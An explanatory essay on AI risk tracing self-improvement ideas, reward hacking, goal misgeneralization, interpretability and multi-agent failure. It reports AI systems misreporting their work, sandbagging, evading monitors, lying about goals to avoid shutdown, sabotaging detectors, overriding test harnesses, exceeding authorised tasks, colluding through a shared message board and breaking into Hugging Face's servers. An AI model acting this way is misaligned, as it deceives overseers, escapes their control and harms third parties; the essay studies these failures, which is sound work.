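Early arguments about dangerous AI did not assume deep learning. In 1965 I. J. Good, a mathematician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the war, imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He also thought it would probably contain a great deal of artificial neural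 circuitry, so he did not expect people to write all of it by hand.

In 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that programmers write a "seed AI", a program less capable than a person that could understand and improve its own code. Each improvement would make it better at finding the next one. The threat is that the programmers make a mistake in the seed's goals and the program becomes much more capable than they are before they notice. It would then prevent them from changing the goals, for the same reasons that the cauldron robot protects its task from the off switch. The programmers would therefore have to get its goals right, or at least make it accept correction, before it could improve much without them.

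EURISKO was an early test of whether a program could improve itself. Lisp has two equality tests, and EURISKO found that it could replace the slower one with the faster one in parts of its own code. Most of these replacements introduced bugs, though a few helped. Lenat had also hoped it would improve the code that controlled its overall operation, but every such change caused bugs. He compared large programs to structures in unstable equilibrium, in which a random change is likely to break something.

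A seed AI therefore has to be good at programming before it can improve itself. People would have to write a program that understands programs, and that understanding is a large part of what they hoped the AI would develop on its own. Even then, an explosion would require each round of improvement to make the next round at least as productive. Yudkowsky nonetheless worried that reimplementing EURISKO could be dangerous, according to *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*. EURISKO's record gives little support for that worry, although AI companies now use learned models, which are much better at programming, to help build their successors.

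### Impossible, or only slower

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that AI researchers had repeated the same mistake for 70 years. They kept building their own knowledge into programs, which helped at first, but general methods that could use more computing power eventually did better. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He named two such general methods, search and learning.

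Sutton argues against hand-written knowledge, though people often cite him against hand-written AI in general. Search is one of the two methods he says win, and people can write a search program in a few pages. But a planner that searches for ways to affect the world also needs a model of the world, which people have found hard to write.

Perception is the clearest example. In a 2012 photo-labelling competition, a neural network missed the right label in all five of its guesses 15.3% of the time. The runner-up, which used visual features designed by people, did so 26.2% of the time, and even it used learning to turn those features into labels. Most people can recognise a friend's face but cannot describe how they do it precisely enough for a programmer to code it. Go was hard for a similar reason. Nobody managed to write a good formula for judging a position, and programs without neural networks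 were only as good as strong amateurs when AlphaGo, a learned system, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

The cost of typing in rules cannot be the whole explanation. Writing ten times as many rules as Cyc has would cost about $2 billion at the same average price per rule, which several companies could afford. But nobody knows which rules to add, and Cyc's first 30 million did not enable it to learn the rest.

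Cyc's failure does not show that no readable program could recognise faces or predict people. The limit may have been the human programmers rather than what programs can do. People work slowly, forget exceptions and cannot state much of what they know, and an AI system that writes code might not have the same limits. But a readable program for these tasks may still not exist, because the knowledge it needs might have no short form.

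Someone could technically write such a program by printing a trained network's calculations as billions of lines of arithmetic in ordinary source code. The printed program would do whatever the network does and be just as hard to understand, so turning a learned model into source code would not make it safer. The open question is whether people could write a general and dangerous program without copying a learned model.

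Nobody has shown that a hand-written planner that could threaten civilisation is impossible. The evidence supports only the claim that hand-written AI progresses more slowly than learned AI, by about two years in chess and by an unknown and perhaps enormous amount in perception and common sense. For now, such a planner fails the first condition, that somebody can build it. As long as companies can train neural networks, they will probably build a dangerous learned system long before anyone writes an equally capable one by hand. A ban on training large networks would give researchers more time and more reason to develop hand-written AI.

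## A language model that learned to cheat in training

Companies now train their most capable systems instead of writing them, and training can teach a model things its developers never intended. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a detailed example in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues. A language model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to lie about its goals and sabotage safety research, although nobody had trained it to do either.

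### How the model learned to cheat

After a language model learns to predict text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a task, a program called the reward function scores the attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. On programming tasks, the score often comes from tests. If the task is to write a function that sorts a list, the tests run it on several lists and compare the results with the correct answers.

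In Anthropic's study, the model could get full marks without solving the problem. When a program ends, it passes a number to whatever started it, and 0 means nothing went wrong. A solution that ended itself with a 0 before the tests ran therefore counted as a success. The model could also return an object programmed to equal everything, which matched every correct answer, or add a file that made the testing software report failures as passes. Researchers call this kind of specification gaming "reward hacking" because the objective is a training reward.

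MacDiarmid and colleagues told the model about these tricks instead of waiting for it to discover them. They either described the tricks in its instructions or first trained it on invented articles and blog posts about them. They then ran RL on tasks from Anthropic's real training that they knew to be vulnerable, and the model learned to cheat.

### What else the model learned

The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that when someone asked the model about its goals, it wrote in its private reasoning that its real objective was to hack Anthropic's servers and that admitting this would get it shut down. It then answered that it wanted to help people. It also cooperated with imaginary criminals. When the researchers asked for help with the code for their study, it sometimes wrote a deliberately weak tool for detecting misbehaviour.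 It sabotaged the code in a minority of attempts, but reasoned deceptively about its goals much more often.

Researchers call this pattern emergent misalignment. Training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces many other kinds. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the first known case, in which a model trained to write insecure code later praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. EURISKO's self-crediting rule also exploited a score, but that one readable rule did all the cheating and the rest of the program worked as before.

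Belrose had expected training's preference for simple solutions to weaken any secret plan that did not improve performance. Lying about its goals did not improve this model's test scores, yet training strengthened the lying along with the cheating. The preference for simplicity may even have contributed to the lying. Dubiński and colleagues cite work by Soligo and others which found that models learn broad misalignment by default, not a narrow version confined to the training task. Learning to misbehave in general may require a smaller change to a network than learning to misbehave only in programming tests.

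Anthropic's most successful remedy, "inoculation prompting", suggests why the behaviours came together. The instructions during training tell the model that cheating is allowed. The model still cheats, but Dubiński and colleagues report that wider misalignment fell by 75 to 90% in Anthropic's tests, which did not include the permission. Strict warnings against cheating increased it. The usual explanation is that the model learned from human writing, in which people who break rules also tend to lie and do harm. On this view, each successful cheat strengthens the habits of a rule-breaker unless the instructions allow cheating as part of the task.

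Fixing the tests also prevents the problem, but only if developers find every gap. Anthropic also tried reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of the answers supply the reward. This removed the misalignment from ordinary chat, but up to 70% of it remained in some evaluations where the model used tools to carry out tasks. Training on a wider variety of situations worked better.

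### Mixed replications and disputed remedies

The study shows that cheating can lead to worse behaviour, but not how often this would happen in normal training. The researchers had told the model about the tricks and picked tasks where those tricks worked. Outsiders also cannot examine Anthropic's tasks or the model's weights.

In 2026 other researchers repeated the experiment with models that anyone can download. Most of these models learned to cheat, but the wider misalignment varied from model to model and from run to run. Much of the misalignment came from a single test, in which the model could frame a colleague. Another team left out the hints and the invented documents, and used a more varied set of programming tasks. Its two models cheated often, sometimes on unfamiliar tasks too, but showed almost no wider misalignment, so a model can cheat habitually without becoming generally hostile.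 The invented documents may have taught Anthropic's model to see "reward hacking" as a single trait that goes with malice, or the second team's training may have been too short or too focused on programming to cause wider misalignment.

The remedies are also disputed. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on small sets of bad examples, applied several common remedies, and then asked the models questions that resembled the bad examples. In one experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no harmful answers to standard test questions, but 8.7% of its answers were harmful when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. A developer who tested this model on 10,000 conversations, ten of them about fishing trips, would have about a 40% chance of seeing no harmful answers.

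Inoculation prompting left similar triggers. The researchers trained models to give answers that fit Hitler's biography, under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the trained models rarely or never called themselves Hitler without an instruction, but nearly always did when given the original one. Even the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" could bring the persona back.

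These experiments were small and used no RL, so they do not refute Anthropic's result. Anthropic's model also learned from its own attempts and wrote out its reasoning, and Dubiński and colleagues found that both reduce harmful answers. When GPT-4.1 learned from its own answers instead of another model's, harmful answers under the original instruction fell from 21.6% to 11.6%. In a different model, including reasoning in the training cut them from 18.4% to 3.1%. The remedy probably does reduce misalignment in real training, but passing standard tests cannot show that none is left.

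Changing what a model has read about cheating seems to work less well than giving it permission to cheat at the time. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. They then gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that honest solutions failed and cheating was rewarded. The documents did not prevent the wider misalignment.

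### The agent that learned to go right

Anthropic's model cheated because the reward function rewarded the wrong behavior. A learned system can also acquire the wrong aim when the reward is exactly what its designers wanted. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts on the left, avoids monsters and obstacles, and collects a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a neural network to play it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The network got 10 points for collecting the coin and none for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the far right.

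When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still jumping over obstacles and avoiding monsters competently. Getting the coin and going to the right-hand end had earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward could not be used to distinguish the intended goal from the other, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. They formally define it as a case where an agent gets a low reward in a new situation, but pursuit of some other goal explains its actions better than a policy with no goal does. They think this could be worse than an agent that stops working in a new situation, which can cause accidents, because an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can use all its abilities to reach a very bad outcome.

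Whether the CoinRun agent had a goal in any deeper sense is debatable. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, a similar agent got the misplaced coin in 59.13% of levels, while a program that chose at random among three ways of moving right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have learned little more than a habit of moving right and some skill at staying alive. But a habit like this is enough to cause harm if the system is powerful and the habit stops matching what people want.

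Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in only 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' behavior. An agent that ignored the coin would lose the reward in only about 1% of all levels, assuming it still hit the coin by accident in about 55% of the randomized ones, yet that was enough to change what most agents learned. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere.

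Both repairs required the researchers to know which two goals the training had not distinguished. In another of Langosco's experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The researchers had never specified whether colour or shape mattered, and a real task may contain thousands of such ambiguities that nobody notices.

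A reader can find the cauldron robot's faulty aim in the function that scores outcomes. The CoinRun agent's code contains no instruction to go right, so people had to infer the aim from its behaviour. Inferring a language model's aim is harder because several aims can lead to the same cheating. A model might aim for a high reward on the current task, for example, or it might have learned to make tests pass without any concept of reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks, so safety researchers should not plan only for reward-seeking.

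### The reward function is ordinary code

Steven Byrnes puts more of the blame on the human-written code. In *Reward button alignment* (2025), he points out that the reward function is part of an RL agent's source code, and that programmers can make it whatever they like. If they connect it to a button on the wall, the AI will generally want someone to press the button, much as a few doses of an addictive drug make a person want more.

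He argues more broadly, in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), that almost every reward function researchers have published would eventually produce an AI that pretends to cooperate while looking for a chance to take over. He calls these functions "behaviorist" because they judge only what the AI visibly does, so they penalize lying only when it is caught.

Suppose an AI earns 1 point for each lie and loses 10 if its overseers catch it. If they catch half of all lies, lying indiscriminately averages 1 − 5 = −4 points per lie, so training discourages it. Lying only when the chance of getting caught is 2% averages 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 points, so training encourages it. Better overseers leave fewer opportunities to lie undetected, but they also reward the AI for recognising the ones that remain.

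A reward function could avoid this by looking inside the AI and penalising the intention to deceive. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes suggests that human brains do something similar, because the innate drives behind morality and following norms respond partly to a person's own thoughts, not only to what others can observe. Nobody knows how to write a reliable version for an AI, and one that misread the AI's thoughts would teach it to think in ways the function misses.

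Byrnes is mainly concerned with future AI that learns somewhat like a brain. He thinks the argument applies equally to language models if they come to get most of their ability from RL instead of from predicting text. Today's models still get much of their character from text, which may be why Anthropic's model changed so much when its instructions called cheating acceptable. The argument also assumes that the AI can tell when it can get away with lying, and that training leads it to generalise in this way. The team whose models became habitual cheats found no such general drive. The models often tried one familiar trick on a new task and then gave up.

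Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares emphasise what training produces. In *Grown, Not Crafted*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they accept that AIs are code running on computers, but say that such systems violate many of the assumptions people make about handcrafted software.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Byrnes is describing the human-written code that causes the problem, while Yudkowsky and Soares are describing the learned system that results. Byrnes also lists goal misgeneralization as a separate problem, so he does not think that the right reward function would guarantee the right aim. The practical difference is where they look for a solution. Byrnes treats alignment as the problem of deciding which source code to write and which training environments to use, which leaves open the possibility that somebody will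 solve it. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone will solve it in time, so they want governments to stop the training of more powerful systems.

Readable code is of limited help here. Anyone reading the scoring program in Anthropic's study could have seen that a 0 counted as success, but not that rewarding it would lead the model to lie about hacking servers. The gaps are also more than separate bugs to fix. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that reward hacking has become systemic because large models can reason about how developers evaluate them. In one of the 2026 experiments, researchers made the tests impossible to overwrite, so the model replaced the program that ran the commands with one that always reported success.

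A reward function only outputs a number, so it could not cause a catastrophe by itself. The same few lines of reward code might turn a small network into a harmless game-player and a very capable one into something dangerous. A catastrophe of this kind therefore requires both the human-written reward function and the learned model.

### How far people can read a model in late 2026

Developers could catch a bad aim before it did any harm if they could read it in the model's weights, and they have made real progress toward that. At each position in a text, a language model keeps a long list of numbers that every layer reads and updates, but only the final version translates directly into a next word. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which translates the earlier versions into words.

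They calculate how a small change in the numbers at layer ℓ, written *h*_ℓ, would affect the final numbers at the same position and later ones. They average this over a thousand texts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂*h*_final/∂*h*_ℓ

Multiplying *h*_ℓ by J_ℓ and then applying the model's usual translation into words gives a ranked list of words the model is inclined to use at some point, even if it never uses them. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the answer.

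The J-lens also showed signs of bad intentions. The words "secretly" and "trick" appeared in a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code. In some safety tests the lens showed "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised the test. When the researchers suppressed those signals, the model sometimes behaved worse, so its good behaviour had depended partly on recognising the test.

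A safety inspector could use the J-lens, but it reveals much less than reading a program's code does. It finds only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and it can't show most of what the model represents. The researchers in the malicious-code example also knew what they were looking for, and an unfamiliar model might have an aim that no single word describes. Large models therefore remain black boxes in the strict sense, though people can now see parts of their processing.

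A model's written reasoning is easier to read, but it may leave out what matters. In one of the 2026 replications, a model wrote normal-looking reasoning about a problem and then cheated. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, says that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected, and it could sometimes commit sabotage undetected.

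OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from tests in which people instructed the model to hide, and that it found no evidence of secret messages inside innocent-looking reasoning. It also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is encouraging, but if the monitors relied partly on written reasoning, a model that wrote fewer incriminating things would get fewer flags even if it behaved no better.

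### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but announced in late September that it would not. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in the company's own tests, and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks that users had authorised without asking first. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it sometimes used outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe.

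The same model had become less likely to stop early on difficult tasks, a fault that OpenAI calls "model laziness". Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to balance keeping an agent within its limits with letting it push through obstacles. Goal misgeneralization would fit this description. If the model was meant to overcome most obstacles in training, persistence and overstepping would have earned the same reward. But OpenAI has not established the cause and says it will investigate.

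Correction worked in this case because the tests revealed the behaviour and OpenAI was willing to hold the model back, giving up a planned release. The case also shows that alignment can get worse from one version to the next, even at a company that is trying to improve it.

### Whether one model is a complete threat

A model's weights do nothing without other software, although people often describe the danger as a single misaligned model. Even the cheating in Anthropic's study required a conventional program to run the code that the model wrote. OpenAI likewise says that "with the right tools and access", Astra can find and exploit unknown security flaws in well-protected systems.

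Anthropic's model wrote a weak tool for detecting misbehaviour. If the model could only send text to a researcher, the researcher could read the code and reject it. If the model could install code on the company's servers, the tool might go into use before anyone had looked at it. The model would have the same weights and aims in both cases, but with server access it could do more harm and would be harder to stop. A model that could only send text could still persuade a person to act for it, but anyone describing that threat has to explain who the person is and why nobody else intervenes.

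A single model is therefore not a complete threat model, because it leaves open how the system could cause harm on the scale of a civilisation and why nobody would correct it (the second and fourth conditions). This is only partly reassuring, because the missing parts are mostly ordinary software. Companies add that software because a model that can act is more useful than one that can only talk, and a capable model can write much of it itself. Replacing Astra's tools with others that gave similar access would leave most of the danger in place, while replacing Astra itself with the word-counting spam filter would remove the danger even if all the tools stayed.

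The learned model is the decisive part in this sense, but how much harm it can do depends on what it is connected to. Anthropic's cheating model was connected to little, whereas the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had tools, a way out to the internet and hundreds of other agents to work with.

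## The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. Over a weekend in July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into its servers. An agent here is a language model inside a scaffold, which is software that lets it run commands, see the results and continue working. Nobody had told the agents to attack the company. All sides published reports, so we can say with some confidence what the model, the software around it and the people in charge each contributed.

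### What OpenAI was testing

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can attack software. In each task, the agent must use a known flaw in a program to retrieve hidden data called a flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company runs such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. OpenAI left out many of the safeguards in its public products to measure what the models could do without them. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and OpenAI did not intend the agents to reach the internet or one another.

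Many of the tasks were probably impossible. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of them, or 22%. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that ExploitGym's creators estimated that nobody could solve 30 to 40% of the tasks in the intended way. OpenAI's figure may be lower because some models had found flags in unintended ways. For the investigation, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the records of about 1,300 agents.

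### From a request for help to an attack

On 12 May, during training and two months before the attack, an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking for it on an internal server that supplied software packages. Other agents found such notes and started leaving their own. According to OpenAI's longer technical report, an internal team noticed some of these messages in late May, along with internet access that the rules did not allow. On 27 June an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the server in this way, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents overloaded the server on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, erasing the messages, and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

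On the evening of 8 July an agent concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas on the rebuilt server. More than 50 agents joined this new message board within a few hours. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some agents managed others. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger computing budget, and the newcomer sent out hundreds of assignments. Agents acting as recruiters persuaded those whose budgets were nearly used up to run experiments that could ruin their own tasks but would give the others information.

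On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login credentials that users had left exposed on the internet. Early the next morning the same agent got Hugging Face's servers to reveal private data, and by the afternoon another was running commands on them. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began. About 95% of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and nearly all the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 separate actions.

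The attack lost most of its strength at about 01:30 on 12 July, when a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Nobody has explained why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. It found no sign that the agents had altered the public models or datasets, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Meanwhile, agents were breaking into OpenAI's own research systems. An alert about that on 19 July led staff to discover the connection with Hugging Face the next day, and by 25 July OpenAI had stopped all use of the research model.

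### A scoring check that did not exist

By the time of the attack, the agents could already produce the flags without solving their tasks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper, which led them to expect that the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues infer that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, not to steal answers. OpenAI gives more weight to the agents' search for solutions online, though it also describes their worry about the scorer. Both accounts can be true if the agents went to Hugging Face to look for solutions and stayed because they were worried about the scorer.

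OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had, so the attack gained them nothing. The attack was reward hacking, like the cheating by Anthropic's model, but it extended to another company's computers.

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first agent took as permission. A few refused to take part, and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

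The evidence about the agents' motives is weaker than the count of messages, which comes from a copy of the board itself. Many of the records ran to millions of words or word fragments, so Wijk and colleagues had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them. Their account of what the agents wanted therefore depends partly on which passages Sol picked out. Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack, and the researchers cannot rule out that it misled them. OpenAI also chose the period they investigated and could remove confidential details.

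### What each part of the system contributed

The initiative came from the learned model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. When the company reviewed the training records, it found that some tasks were accidentally impossible, and that agents had earned rewards by probing the systems around them or copying hidden answers. Both the probing and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the model.

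The scaffold let some agents work for days and did little to restrain them. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to use the message board. After the incident, the company built a test that measures how often a model attacks surrounding systems while it works on ExploitGym. In early experiments, the scaffold and standing instructions from OpenAI's products reduced that rate, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more, without any change to the weights. This is a large effect if it holds up, but a hundredfold reduction would still have left seven attackers out of 700, and one agent was enough to start the message board.

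The message board mattered because it let agents build on one another's discoveries. Suppose an attack needs three discoveries in a row, and each agent has a 0.2% chance of making any one of them. If 1,200 agents work separately, the chance that at least one makes all three is about 1 in 100,000. If they share everything, the chance that at least one agent makes a given discovery is 91%, and the chance that the group makes all three is about 75%. Real discoveries are not independent like this. The agent that found the credentials also found the first way in, so some agents were probably much better placed than others. But Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

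The agents' isolation depended on conventional software. The package server was not designed to keep its users apart, so in May the agents could use the passwords OpenAI had given them to leave notes there, without exploiting any flaw. They later found previously unknown flaws in both the server and Hugging Face's systems. Security specialists would recognise most of what the agents did next. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the new element was the operator's speed and autonomy, and recommends familiar remedies such as short-lived credentials.

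People chose the tasks and budgets and decided when to restart the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses the warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The company already had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. OpenAI says the current version of the monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That alert would have helped only if the team had stopped the agents. In June, the staff on call investigated an alert and let the run continue.

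### Which single change would have been enough

Cutting every connection between the sandboxes and the outside world would most reliably have protected Hugging Face, because the agents could not have reached it, whatever their training had taught them. But OpenAI thought it had already isolated them, so a promise of better isolation means little unless it also covers flaws that nobody has found yet. Removing the shared server would have been safer than repairing it, but would have required installing every package in advance.

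Other changes would probably have worked too. If the instructions had explained how the scorer worked, the agents would have had no reason to investigate it, but they would then have passed by cheating. Leaving out the 198 unsolved tasks would have removed most of the demand for help, since they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one of the others. OpenAI could have identified these tasks from its own results, but it cannot always know in advance which new tasks are impossible.

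A better-behaved model might also have prevented the break-in. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test, based on the incident, that gives a model a difficult or impossible task. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra could still fail occasionally. If it had passed 300 attempts out of 300, for example, its true failure rate could still be about 1%, or 200 agents in a test with 20,000. OpenAI also designed the test after it knew what had gone wrong, and Astra's successor, GPT-6.1, did go beyond what users had authorised.

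The fault lay in the combination of written software and a learned model, which failed in different ways. The flaws in the package server did no harm as long as its users only installed packages. A conventional program that could not finish its task would have stopped with an error or repeated the same request forever. The model kept looking for other routes and could use each flaw it found. Repairing a flaw closes one route for every model, whereas training a model to stop when a task is impossible could reduce the risk from many routes at once, including those nobody has found. However, the repair is easier to verify.

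### One model with two scaffolds

A scaffold can also change how capable a model is. ARC-AGI-3 is a test of simple turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two headline scores for the same model on the same day in September 2026, 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with another.

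The scaffolds differed mainly in what they let the model remember. ARC Prize's standard scaffold, which is the same for every company's models, carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The other uses two memory features designed by OpenAI, which preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and condense long histories instead of losing the early parts. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that in July, ARC Prize's scaffold discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. With the two features on, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

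| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Scaffold with OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---:|---:|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline scores were measured at different levels of effort, but the gap at maximum effort is still 36 points. At that level, the scaffold with more memory also cost less to test, about $17,000 compared with $26,000.

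Astra's weights and its scaffold both made a large difference to these results. The scaffold contains no strategy for the games, and Sol scored only 38.3% with similar memory features, although on a different set of games. With the standard scaffold, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which corrects the outlet's own earlier coverage, points out that the widely circulated comparison between 7.8% for Sol and 99.9% for Astra uses scores from different scaffolds.

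ARC Prize defends standard settings as the fair way to compare models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. But the higher score is the better guide to danger, because anyone trying to get the most from a model would use the best scaffold. A company that tests a model with a poor scaffold could wrongly conclude that it is too weak to do serious harm. However, ARC Prize warns that its games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike the real world, so even a perfect score is weak evidence of whether a model could cause a catastrophe.

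### Accidents in which every part works

Engineers knew long before language models that a system can fail because of how its parts interact. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow studied disasters such as the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that serious accidents should be expected in systems that have both interactive complexity, meaning their parts can affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling, meaning trouble spreads before people can step in. Critics have objected that it is hard to tell before an accident which systems have these properties.

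Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, went further in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), arguing that an accident can happen without any component failing. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in December 1999. The most likely explanation is that the landing legs jolted their sensors as they unfolded, and the software treated the signal as a touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was still about 40 metres up. Engineers knew that the sensors could produce such signals, and the software met its specification, but the specification did not require it to ignore them. Leveson rejected Perrow's view that such accidents are inevitable. She thought designers should state which interactions are unsafe and make some part of the system responsible for preventing each one.

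The Hugging Face attack only partly fits this pattern, because the agents broke their instructions and some of the software had flaws. The first notes in May fit better, since the package server was storing files for authorised users, as intended. OpenAI had a rule that agents on separate tasks should not communicate, but no part of the system reliably enforced it. The attack was also tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. Hundreds of agents joined within hours, while OpenAI took almost eight weeks from the first sighting of the message board to understand its importance.

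### When no single model is the danger

Eric Drexler hoped that dividing AI into parts would make it safer. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) he proposed Comprehensive AI Services, in which many separate systems each perform a limited task, such as translating a text or designing a circuit, with limited time and resources. Together they could do anything a general agent could, including the research that produces better services, but none would need long-term goals of its own. Drexler also argued that people could stop such systems from colluding by using different kinds of system, restricting communication between them and preventing them from building up a shared history.

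The main objection is that people will want agents anyway. Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that a system that chooses its own actions is more useful than one that only answers questions, and can learn faster by choosing what to try. Richard Ngo, replying to Drexler in 2019, doubted that a collection of services could match a single agent at long-term planning. Companies have since put much effort into building agents, as Branwen expected.

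OpenAI's test looked a little like Drexler's design, because each agent had one task and a limited budget and was supposed to work alone. But nearly all the agents were copies of one model, many had the same problem, and they built up a shared history on the board, which are the conditions Drexler wanted to avoid. The incident shows how easily the conditions needed to prevent collusion can break down without anyone intending it, though it does not refute his claim that people can prevent collusion.

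Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, described a slower disaster in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). In it, companies gradually replace their managers with AI because automated firms decide and grow faster. These firms trade increasingly with one another, forming what Critch calls a "production web", until nobody understands the whole. Their owners see high profits and have no obvious reason to intervene. Eventually the firms use up things people need to live, such as farmland, drinking water and breathable air.

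This outcome could happen even if no firm wanted it. Suppose half of an industry keeps human managers and grows by 10% a year, while the other half automates and grows by 15%. After 20 years the automated firms have 71% of the business. Critch expects correction to fail because a firm that slowed down would only lose its share to the others. Paul Christiano replied that if each firm's AI served its owners, it would warn them and help them coordinate, so the story depends on AI that does not do what its owners want. Critch also has to explain why governments would not step in during the years this would take. They have limited pollution and broken up monopolies before, although intervening might be harder once their own economies and armies depended on the automated firms.

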